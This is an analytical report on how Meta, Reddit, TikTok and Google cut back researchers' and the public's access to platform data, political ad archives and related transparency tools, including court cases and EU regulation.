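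While CrowdTangle was still running, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International listed its main gaps. The tool did not include comments, short-lived "stories", or unverified personal accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. Its terms also prevented researchers from publishing the full raw data they had collected, as *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) notes, so other teams could not easily check their work.

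CrowdTangle caused trouble inside Facebook because outsiders could use it to rank posts. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, began publishing a daily list of the ten American posts with links that had the most likes, comments and shares. Conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often dominated it. Roose reported in July 2021 that executives had argued for months over how to respond. Some complained that the lists misled people, because a post with many reactions had not necessarily reached many users. Others wanted to publish more data, including figures on reach.

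The complaint had some merit. Fraxanet and colleagues later found that people with more extreme political views were more likely to comment on, like or react angrily to the news they saw. Ranking posts by reactions therefore gives extra weight to what the most partisan users react to. Facebook could have fixed this by adding view counts to CrowdTangle. Instead, in April 2021, it broke up the team and moved the staff elsewhere in the company. Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's co-founder and later a co-author of *The Case for Transparency*, left that autumn.

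In August 2021 Facebook launched a quarterly report, which *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) described as a complement to CrowdTangle. It lists the 20 website domains, links, pages and posts that reached the most people in the US. The first published edition suggested that Americans mostly saw posts about pets, cooking and family. Two days later *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had prepared an earlier edition and held it back. The most viewed link in that edition was a news story about a doctor who had died after a Covid-19 vaccination. Facebook then released the earlier edition.

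Other outsiders challenged the reports with their own data. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, had a panel of 1,315 people who shared what appeared in their Facebook feeds. In The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021), sensational outlets such as The Daily Wire did as well as many mainstream ones, and often better. The two sets of figures are compatible because Facebook counted how many people saw something at least once, while The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) counted every time it appeared. A site that appears 50 times in the feeds of a small group of loyal readers ranks much higher on the second count than on the first, so the measure a company chooses to publish affects which sites look popular. The Markup's panel was also tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million US users.

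Even so, the reports were more than publicity. In early 2022, Facebook began counting a link only when users saw a preview of it, and published the top links under both the old and new methods for comparison (Stepanov, 2022, *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022*). The Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on online safety, used the reports to criticise Meta, finding in its *Analyses of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Reports* that most of the top content in the second quarter of 2022 failed basic media-literacy checks. Meta was still updating the *Widely Viewed Content Report* change log in May 2025, nearly four years after the first edition. The reports outlasted CrowdTangle, but readers can see only the lists Meta chooses to make, and cannot look up a rumour in Kenya or anything else outside the American top 20.

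CrowdTangle declined slowly. Facebook stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022. This was the first significant restriction for academics, who had gained access less than three years earlier. Existing users kept their accounts, but Democracy Reporting International said the tool was buggy and that Meta had stopped maintaining it properly. In March 2024 Meta gave five months' notice that it would close CrowdTangle, and it closed the tool on 14 August, 12 weeks before the US presidential election.

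### The Meta Content Library

Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, the Content Library, covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta launched it in late 2023, but approved applicants did not get full access until November 2024, according to Bruns and Vodden in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*. Many researchers therefore had no good substitute in the last months of the US campaign.

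The main change is where researchers analyse the data. CrowdTangle let people download posts and analyse them with any software. The Content Library has a website for searches, but anyone analysing posts in bulk must use a "clean room", a remote computing environment without access to the open web. Researchers write code there in Python or R and can take out little more than summary results.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
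|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Academics, civil society groups and newsrooms, after vetting | Academics and nonprofit researchers with an approved proposal |
| For-profit newsrooms | Yes | No |
| Personal accounts covered | Verified, or at least 50,000 followers | Verified, or at least 1,000 followers (25,000 at first) |
| Comments | No | Yes |
| View counts | Videos only | Yes |
| Export | Posts in bulk | A small share of posts, and summary results |
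| Speed | Live dashboards | Recent posts, but slow analysis in the first clean room |
| Fees | None | $1,000 to start and $371 a month per team in the University of Michigan's clean room |

Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its services and that the Content Library offers more data, a case that rests largely on the middle of this table. Meta is right in several respects. The Content Library includes comments, which researchers need to study abuse or hate speech and which Democracy Reporting International had asked Meta to supply. Its view counts address the executives' earlier complaint about Roose's lists. Its lower follower threshold adds many local politicians and activists whom CrowdTangle missed.

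The argument for a clean room also rests on privacy. Once researchers download posts, Meta cannot make them remove what users later delete or stop them from passing the data on. A clean room solves both problems. Bruns and Vodden consider the concern legitimate but exaggerated, because they know of very few cases in which data sharing among academics caused real harm. They also argue that some deleted posts should be preserved, including those from influence campaigns and politicians.

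The safeguards make research much harder. The newer of the two clean rooms, which is much easier to use, deletes everything in a researcher's working folder on the first day of each month. This removes posts that users have since deleted, but a team that follows a topic for a year has to collect its data again every month. Researchers generally cannot take a sample of posts out of the clean room, label them by hand and bring them back for analysis. They also cannot combine the posts with data from TikTok or X, and can only compare summary results. NetLab UFRJ says the Content Library performs poorly, and the European Commission has opened proceedings against Meta over researchers' access to data.

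The new rules also suit universities much better than the other groups that relied on CrowdTangle. *The World's Growing Information Black Box* (Faust and Arnaudo, 2025) explains that applicants must submit a formal proposal with a fixed research question and get approval from an ethics board, which most civil society groups do not have. A fact-checker who follows rumours during an election cannot know the question in advance. In Faust and Arnaudo's survey of groups that monitor online information around the world, 75% of respondents said that research on platforms had become harder, though only 28 people replied, so the percentage is rough. One organisation in Iraq reported that ten of its employees had used CrowdTangle and that Meta approved one of them for the Content Library.

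Meta could have given academics better data through the Content Library while keeping CrowdTangle open until journalists and smaller groups had a workable alternative. Mozilla and many other organisations asked it to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025, after the 2024 elections, but Meta refused.

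## Data access cut back at Reddit and TikTok

In 2023 Reddit and TikTok also cut back the data outsiders could collect, apparently for different reasons. Reddit started charging for its data as AI companies began to want it, and TikTok removed a search function days after critics had used it to accuse the company of political bias.

### Reddit's free API and Pushshift

Reddit consists of discussion forums, called subreddits, that volunteers moderate. In 2008 it opened a free API, which outside developers used to build phone apps and moderation tools. Reddit was useful to researchers because nearly everything on it was public and sorted by subject. Someone studying opioid withdrawal could go straight to the subreddits where people discussed it.

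The API listed only about the latest 1,000 posts in each subreddit, which made it a poor source of older ones. Researchers could get those from Pushshift, an archive that the programmer Jason Baumgartner started in 2015. It copied posts and comments soon after people wrote them, and anyone could search or download the collection, which held about 5.6 billion comments by April 2019. Many studies of Reddit relied on Pushshift, although Reddit did not run it and had never promised to support it.

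In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API. In May it cut off Pushshift, a searchable archive of Reddit posts, which it said had broken the API's terms. Pushshift's search came back in June, but only for moderators Reddit had approved, and only for moderation work. Researchers could still use copies of the archive they had already downloaded, but lost the easiest way to add new posts.

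### What the charges meant

From 1 July 2023, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* reports that Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, could make more than 7 billion requests a month, which would cost about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. In posts reproduced in *Reddit to Charge for API* (Tsai, 2023), Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, said Reddit had assured him that the price would be reasonable and that the company would not behave like Twitter. Reddit wanted $12,000 for 50 million requests, while Imgur, an image-sharing site, charged him $166 for the same number. Apollo and several other apps closed.

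Nearly 9,000 of the more than 100,000 active subreddits went dark in protest that June, according to Fortune (2023). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that the protest would change nothing because the charges were "a business decision that we're not negotiating on".

The charges were a smaller problem for academics than for app developers. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical research project would cost about $12,000 a year, based on 50 million requests. But they also record that Reddit still allowed 100 free requests a minute, or 52.6 million a year. A researcher who qualified for the free allowance could have made all those requests without paying, if they were spread over a year. Losing Pushshift did more damage, because the free allowance gave researchers no way to search years of old posts.

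### The market for training data

For most of Reddit's history, giving data away cost the company little more than computing power, and the apps that used the data brought in readers. Then companies training large language models began seeking huge quantities of human conversation, and they had the money to buy it. By keeping access free, Reddit was now giving up the income it could earn from selling the data.

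Although researchers were never going to buy a licence, giving them free access could also reduce that income, because an AI company has little reason to pay for posts it can download from a public archive. NetLab UFRJ notes that AI companies can exploit the channels that platforms built for researchers. A platform that wants to sell its data therefore has to close those channels or find a way to restrict them to researchers.

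Reddit protected the value of its data mainly through its terms, which banned AI training without a separate agreement. The price per request was too low to do this by itself. Reddit's API returned up to 100 items per request, so 5.6 billion comments would in principle have cost only about $13,000. Apps paid far more because they repeatedly fetched the same popular pages for different users. Huffman stated the aim openly in April 2023, when he told *The New York Times* that Reddit should not give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

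The licences followed in early 2024, as Reddit prepared to go public. Its IPO filing valued its first data agreements at $203 million over two to three years. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* puts Google's licence at roughly $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a licence that May, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes the Google and OpenAI deals as worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reddit had lost $90.8 million in 2023 on revenue of $804 million, according to Fortune (2024), so Google's annual payment alone equalled about two-thirds of that loss.

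Licences have since become a small part of the business. Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which advertising brought in $847 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The remaining $48 million, or about 5%, came from licences and everything else. Investors still care about the licences, though. Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, the day after it reported strong results but no new data deal.

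AI companies now also threaten Reddit's advertising revenue, because people who get an answer based on Reddit posts from Google's search results may never visit the site. In July 2026, International Business Times covered reports that Reddit would not extend Google's licence (*Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google*, 2026). A week later, Huffman declined to discuss new agreements.

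### Reddit's later limits and its defence

Reddit later restricted other ways of collecting its posts. In August 2025 it said it would limit the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, to Reddit's homepage because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. That November it stopped letting people create their own API credentials. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires everyone to get explicit approval before collecting any data through the API. Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only* that Reddit would begin testing a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI scraping and partly to improve its advertising.

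Some of Reddit's reasons concern its users. Like Meta, it wants posts that people delete to disappear from researchers' copies. In its policy, Reddit tells researchers to keep data only as long as they need it for a project, and to rerun their queries on the latest export so that deleted posts drop out. It also bans attempts to identify users. These are sensible protections on a site where people write candidly under pseudonyms.

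But the privacy argument is hard to reconcile with Reddit's licences. Reddit can require an AI company to erase its stored copy of a deleted post, but this does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Reddit also complains that AI companies profit from posts they took without paying. That is a good reason to restrict those companies but, as with X, it does not justify restricting non-commercial researchers.

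Reddit has offered academics a partial replacement, Reddit for Researchers, in collaboration with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing private data. Social Media Today reported that Reddit promised to maintain researchers' access when it tightened its rules on commercial use. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program Is Growing* lists projects on political discourse, health information and AI-generated content, and quotes participants who praise the balance between privacy and access. But OpenMined helped design the programme, so it is not neutral. Burnat and Davidson found that Reddit had approved about 34% of the applications whose outcomes they could trace, but they warn that their sample was incomplete and not random.

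The conditions also rule out some ordinary research. The *Responsible Builder Policy* bans inferring users' health, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Read literally, it would forbid a Reddit version of Munmun De Choudhury's work on predicting depression from Twitter posts. Researchers also need written permission to train any machine-learning model, even a simple program for detecting hate speech. The section for researchers covers university academics and people already in Reddit for Researchers, so journalists and many nonprofits have no obvious way to get access. Reddit may have to widen access in Europe because the EU designated it a very large online platform in August 2026.

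### TikTok's hashtag search

TikTok never had a long period of open access. One of the few public sources of data about it was the Creative Center, a website for advertisers where anyone could look up how many posts used a given hashtag.

In November 2023, TikTok responded to claims that it favoured pro-Palestinian videos by using hashtag counts to argue that Instagram showed a similar pattern. The following month, the Network Contagion Research Institute, working with Rutgers University, applied the same method to subjects sensitive for the Chinese government, because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared 60 hashtags on the two services. On pop culture and American politics, Instagram had roughly two posts for each one on TikTok, about in line with the services' user numbers. The ratio was 11 to 1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs, 15 to 1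 for Taiwan and 38 to 1 for Tibet. The institute concluded that there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to China's interests.

The study was weak evidence for that conclusion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the counts covered each platform's whole history. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had years of posts from times when Americans paid more attention to Tibet. Instagram's users are also older than TikTok's. J. Nathan Matias, a critic of TikTok's secrecy who had helped bring a lawsuit to protect independent research on the platform, commented under Schneier's *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (2024) that post counts cannot show whether an algorithm is biased. He added that TikTok's use of an unreliable method did not justify others using it.

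The platforms' different ages cannot explain every result. Most hashtags supporting Ukraine presumably date from after Russia's 2022 invasion, yet their ratio was 8.5 to 1. But the study also counted 225 million TikTok posts with a hashtag supporting Kashmir, almost ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in its sample. The institute took this as a sign of manipulation, but an error in TikTok's count is at least as plausible.

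The Network Contagion Research Institute found that TikTok had removed the hashtag search on Christmas Day, days after the institute's report came out, according to Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*. TikTok had also disabled direct links to some of the political hashtags that the institute had tracked. A TikTok spokesperson said that people had "misused the Center's search function to draw inaccurate conclusions". The institute later wrote that the removal had made its findings impossible to replicate.

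In January 2024 TikTok also stopped showing each hashtag's view count in its app and displayed only the number of posts. The company told the *Washington Post* that this matched industry practice (Harwell 2024, *TikTok removes feature that critics used to study Israel-Gaza war videos*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate had used the view counts to study videos that promoted steroids and eating disorders, so the change affected research unrelated to China.

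TikTok had good reason to object to the December study, but removing the data was a poor response. The Cato Institute had asked for a better study, limited to a period when both platforms existed. TikTok could have published dated counts for the disputed hashtags and let others carry out that study.

### The TikTok Research API

TikTok's spokesman told Harwell that academics had other ways to study its content. The main one was the Research API, which TikTok launched in early 2023. At first only researchers at nonprofit American universities could apply. TikTok extended the API to Europe that July. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes that decision mainly to the Digital Services Act.

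Applicants in Europe could also be refused access. A Slovak research institute applied to TikTok in December 2023 and waited more than four months to be told that it was ineligible as an institution, according to KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door*. TikTok has since widened eligibility, and on its *Research Tools* page it now invites applications from universities in the United States, Canada and most of Europe, from nonprofits in the EU, and from Brazilian researchers who study young people's safety online. Most nonprofits must work in a closed computing environment, where TikTok can monitor their analysis.

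TikTok's first contract terms alarmed researchers. Under the terms described in *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* (Bak-Coleman, 2023), researchers had to give TikTok a copy of any paper at least 30 days before publication. This gave TikTok a month to prepare a rebuttal, though not the power to veto the paper. Researchers also had to check every 15 days whether posts in their data had disappeared from TikTok, and delete any that had. Bak-Coleman warned that TikTok could delete posts from its own servers and so force a researcher to destroy the evidence behind a critical finding. That case was hypothetical, but the deletion rule was a practical problem even if TikTok acted in good faith, because universities and journals often require researchers to keep their data.

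NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics argued in *The Problem With TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* that other platforms' terms were much the same as TikTok's. YouTube also asked for advance notice of publications and required researchers to refresh their data every 30 days.

Some of the data was also wrong. For *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams compared the API's figures with those on TikTok's website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data collected before July 2024, the API regularly returned view counts that were several orders of magnitude too low. Its counts of likes, shares and comments were unreliable too. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues say TikTok appeared to have fixed the counts in September 2024, but their audit the next year still found public videos missing.

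In February 2024, TikTok was directing academics to the Research API while the API was still returning badly wrong view counts. The errors may have been accidental, but a researcher who had lost the public hashtag figures and switched to the API could have reached worse conclusions than before.

### Separating commercial motives from avoiding scrutiny

The timing of both decisions hints at the companies' motives. Reddit announced its charges less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and applied them to apps whose developers had no interest in criticising it. TikTok cut back access within days of a hostile report. But TikTok may have believed the report was misleading, as some independent experts did, and the timing doesn't show whether it wanted to stop bad research or all research.

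Knowing who can still get the data, and on what conditions, would help explain why a company restricted access. A company protecting its revenue should be willing to sell data to critics at the same price as to anyone else. Refusing to sell to critics, or forbidding customers to publish unfavourable findings, would suggest that the company wants to avoid scrutiny.

Reddit's conduct looks mostly commercial by this standard. It still sells access to marketing companies such as Meltwater, which announced that it had become an official data partner (Meltwater, 2026). Even some paying customers now get less Reddit data. Brandwatch (2026), which sells social media analysis, told its clients that from 28 August they would get only 13 months of Reddit history, and new posts only after a delay. TikTok, by contrast, offered no paid version of the hashtag search. It removed political topics from the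 Creative Center while keeping it open to advertisers, a choice that is hard to explain by cost.

Records of research applications would provide another test. If a company rejects studies of elections or child safety more often than equally careful studies of music, cost is unlikely to be the reason. Burnat and Davidson noticed that the projects TikTok approved mostly concerned users' behaviour or the platform's benefits. But without the rejected applications, nobody can tell whether TikTok rejected critical projects or received few of them.

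Internal documents from the time of the decision would be the most direct evidence, especially any about licence revenue, running costs or a particular study. TikTok's public statement comes fairly close, because the company linked its removal of the hashtag search to the conclusions people had drawn from it and did not mention cost.

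## Public archives of political advertising

Facebook, Google and Twitter opened public archives of political adverts in 2018 so that outsiders could scrutinise the adverts. Before then, an online political advert usually reached only the people the campaign targeted and left no public record once it stopped running. Newspapers and rival parties had little chance of finding out what a campaign had told those voters.

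Facebook opened its archive, the Ad Library, in May 2018. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), the archive shows each political advert, the account that ran it, who paid, roughly how much they spent and how many people saw it, broken down by age, gender and place. A hypothetical entry might show that a group called Ohioans for Lower Bills spent between $1,000 and $1,499 on a video about electricity prices, and that most of its viewers were women over 55. At first, such an entry would not have shown whether the group had asked for that audience or Facebook's software had chosen it.

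The companies were under pressure in the United States and Ireland. After Russian groups bought Facebook adverts around the 2016 US election, senators introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017, which would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political adverts and their buyers. Facebook built some of what the senators wanted into the Ad Library. In Ireland, Liz Carolan and other campaigners collected adverts from people's feeds before the May 2018 abortion referendum, and found that American, British and untraceable groups were advertising to Irish voters. Carolan recalls in The Irish Times' *Deletion of Jim Gavin ads shows we can't rely on big tech* (2025) that Facebook and Google abruptly restricted referendum adverts shortly before the vote, and introduced their archives soon afterwards.

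The Honest Ads Act did not pass in the Congress where it was first introduced, but Facebook and Google kept their American archives of political ads open. The threat of the bill may explain why they created the archives, but it can't be the only reason they kept them.

### How complete the archives were

The quality of a political advert archive depends on how well the company identifies political adverts. Facebook relies mainly on advertisers to declare them. It also checks undeclared adverts, mostly with software, and takes down any it judges to be political. Those adverts stay in the archive for seven years, but without the name of whoever paid for them. If Facebook misses an undeclared political advert, it disappears from the Ad Library as soon as it stops running, as non-political adverts do.

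The early audits were small. In *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), volunteers shared the adverts they saw during Brazil's 2018 election. A classifier identified 835 of the 38,110 adverts (2.2%) as undeclared political adverts that Facebook had missed. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), researchers tested for the opposite mistake by submitting 238 harmless adverts, for things such as Veterans Day events and national parks, before the 2018 US midterms. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of them and Google blocked none. Google's result is hard to interpret, because a company that barely enforced its policy would also have blocked none.

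Google also had fewer types of advert to identify than Facebook. It archived only "election ads", while Facebook also archived adverts about social issues. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, asked Google to widen its definition (Liberties, 2024).

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) ran the largest audit, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*. The archive's API returns only adverts that Facebook already treats as political, so they scraped the Ad Library's website about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021. They collected 33.8 million adverts from 215,030 advertisers that had run at least one known political advert, and checked each advert again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had marked it as political.

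The researchers counted the adverts Facebook missed by checking pages that plainly belonged to politicians, parties and political organisations. Facebook's rules require these advertisers to declare every advert they run, so any undeclared advert that Facebook did not catch was a mistake. To estimate how many adverts Facebook had wrongly marked as political, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 adverts from the United States.

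| Undeclared adverts | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook marked as political | 32,487 | 40,191 |
| Facebook did not mark | 116,963 | Not counted |

The *Summary of findings* from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that took part in the audit, says that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of these adverts. The figure matches the table but is a poor guide to how complete the archive was. It excludes about 4.1 million adverts that advertisers declared themselves, and all the ordinary adverts that Facebook rightly ignored. When the declared adverts are included, Facebook's archive contained about 95% of the adverts that the audit found from obviously political advertisers.

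Facebook's archive was fairly complete because most political advertisers declared their adverts. Of the 122,973 adverts that obviously political advertisers failed to declare, Facebook caught 6,010, or 4.9%. The archive was therefore good for studying ordinary campaigns but poor for finding advertisers who wanted to hide. Facebook missed less than 1% of the adverts from obviously political advertisers in the United States, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia.

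The number of wrongly marked adverts is less certain. Working from Facebook's written policy, the three researchers judged 166 of the 300 adverts in the sample not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. The table counts the disputed adverts as correct decisions, which favours Facebook, but it also assumes that the American error rate applied worldwide. Better software won't fully solve the problem, since even specialists could not agree on nearly a quarter of the adverts.

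Facebook's enforcement had not improved much by 2024. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) estimated in *Beyond the Guidelines* that Meta acted on only 7.7% of undeclared political adverts in 16 EU countries, and that over 60% of the adverts it did act on fell outside its own definition of a political advert. They could check this more easily than Le Pochat and colleagues because the DSA by then required Meta to publish all adverts aimed at people in the EU.

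### Washington State and Maryland

Washington State has had a campaign disclosure law since 1972. It requires anyone who sells political advertising to keep records that the public can inspect, and in 2018 the state regulator specified how this applies to online platforms. A platform must tell anyone who asks the exact cost of an advert, who paid and how, the audience it targeted and reached, and how many times it appeared. The platform must either reply within two business days or publish the information on a website.

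Facebook's archive already held much of the information that Washington State required. The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) lists the missing details, including the sponsor's street address, the exact cost, the payment details and the targeted audience. In December 2018 Facebook paid a $200,000 penalty for failing to answer two requests fully. It then announced that it would no longer accept adverts about Washington's candidates, elections or ballot measures. Google also stopped carrying political adverts in the state.

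Facebook's legal trouble continued after its ban because political adverts kept appearing on its services. Three people made 12 requests for information about adverts, and the state sued in April 2020. In October 2022 a trial court found 822 violations, one for each advert in each request that Meta had not answered properly. All came from requests made in 2019 and 2021, after Facebook had announced the ban. The court imposed the maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation and tripled it because Meta had broken the law intentionally, for a total of $24.66 million. It added $10.5 million in legal costs. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest for a campaign finance violation in US history.

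Meta argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by making political adverts so burdensome that no platform would rationally carry them. It also said that few people used the information and that less wealthy candidates had lost a cheap way to reach voters.

The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000, less than a hundredth of the eventual penalty. Meta's expert replied that finding every political advert would require continuing human review, but did not estimate the cost. Meta conceded that it could comply. The trial judge concluded that the company simply did not want to "let the public see how the sausage is made".

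Le Pochat and colleagues' audit found that Facebook missed most of the political adverts that advertisers had not declared. This gives Meta's argument that such adverts are hard to find more support than the courts gave it. But a ban doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a company has to recognise a political advert before it can refuse or archive it.

A state appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024, and the Washington Supreme Court did so on 18 June 2026. Six of its nine justices agreed that Meta was liable, though for different reasons. The other three wanted a trial court to examine the burden on Meta first. The justices did not reach a majority to either affirm or reverse the penalty, so it stood.

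Maryland required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to disclose who had bought political adverts and at what price. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the state enforce the law against news publishers. The court reasoned that candidates will usually accept disclosure because they want to win, but publishers carry adverts for money and may stop selling them if complying costs too much, which would reduce political speech. The court limited its ruling to news outlets and expressly did not address social media.

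The two courts disagreed about what it means when a company stops selling political adverts. The court in Maryland's case treated the likelihood that publishers would do so as a reason to block the law. In Washington, the lead opinion treated Meta's ban as a business decision that the state had not forced. If the Maryland reasoning applied to social media, a platform could strengthen its case against a disclosure law by leaving the market, which seems a poor incentive. But under the Washington reasoning, a state could impose rules so burdensome that every platform left, and still hold the platforms responsible for leaving.

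On 13 November 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that only three people requested information under the law between 2018 and 2021. The Washington Supreme Court had already rejected the same argument because one journalist's request can inform many readers. As of early December, the US Supreme Court had not decided whether to take the case.

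### The EU regulation and Google's missing archive

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires platforms to label political adverts and publish who paid for them, how much they paid, and how the advertiser chose the audience. It also restricts the use of personal data for targeting.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect. It cited "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" in a statement reproduced by Cnam (2025), a French higher education institution. Meta followed on 25 July 2025, citing "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties", according to Agence Europe's *Meta bans political advertising on its platforms*. TikTok and Microsoft also excluded political adverts.

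The companies objected above all to the definition, which covers adverts designed to influence elections or any "legislative or regulatory process", down to the local level. A charity's advert asking a town council to save a bus route could plausibly count. Google complained that such a broad category would be hard to identify, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to halt political ads in EU over new regulations*. The complaint is reasonable, given how often Le Pochat and colleagues disagreed about adverts on social issues. But Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bans political advertising "as defined under EU Regulation 2024/900", so Google still has to apply that definition, though it avoids having to collect and publish details about each advert.

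Some supporters of transparency also blame the law. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers went too far by adding limits on targeting to a transparency law, and that the platforms would probably have accepted a narrower one. The group has monitored online political adverts for years and opposed the bans, so it isn't just repeating the companies' case. But Google and Meta also left the market in Washington, where the law had no limits on targeting.

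Google also said in its notice of 5 August 2025 that it would close its EU political advertising report, but that past election adverts would "remain publicly accessible" in its general advertising archive, subject to its retention policies.

On 28 September, Carolan noticed that political adverts from EU countries had disappeared from Google's archive. Until the previous week, anyone could look up these adverts going back to 2018, with the amounts spent and the audiences targeted. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* confirmed that the archive no longer showed them for any EU country. It is unclear whether Google destroyed the records or only stopped displaying them. Either way, historians of Irish elections can no longer consult them unless somebody outside Google kept a copy.

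The regulation did not require Google to remove old adverts, and a company that stops selling political adverts can still keep its old ones online at little cost. The loss was also greater than when Twitter closed its free API, which stopped researchers from collecting new data but left them with what they had already downloaded. People who relied on Google's archive had less reason to make copies, because the archive was supposed to preserve the adverts for them.

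Meta's Ad Library remained open, and researchers used it to study Hungary's April 2026 election. But Liberties reports that platforms discontinued their dedicated archives of political adverts, and that their general ad archives are hard to search.

### Why leaving was cheap

A company can avoid a duty to disclose political adverts by ceasing to carry them. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) records that French rules led Twitter to ban political campaign adverts in France in 2019, and that Google banned adverts on matters of public debate there for part of that spring. Twitter banned political adverts worldwide later that year.

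A company can more easily stop selling political adverts in a market where they bring in little revenue. Advertisers in Le Pochat and colleagues' data spent between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion on political adverts worldwide, and American advertisers accounted for more than four-fifths of that. German advertisers spent $13 million to $30 million. The period included a US presidential election, which inflates the American share, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Meta gave up little by ending political advertising in Europe and would lose far more by doing so in the United States.

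The DSA's advertising rules are harder to avoid because they require the largest platforms to publish every advert they show in the EU. Meta would have to stop selling all adverts there to avoid them. The requirement is less useful to historians, however, because it ends a year after an advert last appears.

Some political adverts also got past the bans. Earlier, when Facebook paused political adverts after the 2020 US election, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only declared political adverts ran 71,426 undeclared ones. In Hungary, most political adverts disappeared after the 2025 bans, but Political Capital (2025), a Budapest research institute, found serious gaps in enforcement at both Google and Meta. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* reports that Meta often removed individual adverts quickly but failed to recognise when a new page continued the same campaign. Carolan (2026)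 reports that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political adverts before Cyprus's May 2026 election, many of them through candidates' official accounts.

An advert that runs despite a ban is harder to study than one in a working archive, because it has no declared sponsor. However, far fewer people may see such adverts. Who Targets Me found a few hundred such adverts that mentioned German parties before the 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt, but they reached few people and hardly any came from official campaigns.

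The EU plans to replace the companies' archives with a public one, which will keep each advert for seven years after it last appears. Until it opens, researchers depend largely on what campaigns report about themselves. In the October 2025 Dutch election, only 43 of 65 campaigns named the media channels they had used, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025). The D66 party, which spent the most, did not name its channels.

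The European Commission opened a pilot version of its political ad repository on 12 October 2026, a year after the EU's political advertising regulation took effect. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers can use it voluntarily until its official launch, when it will become mandatory, and that the Commission had not set a launch date.

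## Reports on government requests for user data

Many technology companies publish how often governments ask them for information about their users. These transparency reports have lasted better than most research tools and advertising archives. Google published the first in April 2010 and has continued since.

A typical report covers six months and sorts requests by the kind of data sought. OpenAI separates "non-content" requests, such as a subpoena for a user's name and payment details, from "content" requests, such as a search warrant for a user's conversations with ChatGPT. A third category covers emergencies in which someone could die or be seriously injured. For each category, OpenAI reports the number of requests, how many led it to disclose data, and how many accounts were affected. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests. The report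 does not identify the agencies that made the requests.

### From one company to an industry norm

Google launched its report as an online tool with figures for the second half of 2009. In *Greater transparency around government* (2010), Google said it planned to update the figures every six months and argued that openness would lead to less censorship. US authorities had made 3,560 requests for user data, second only to Brazil's 3,663, according to Dark Reading's *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data*. The tool did not list China. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, hoped that other companies would publish similar figures.

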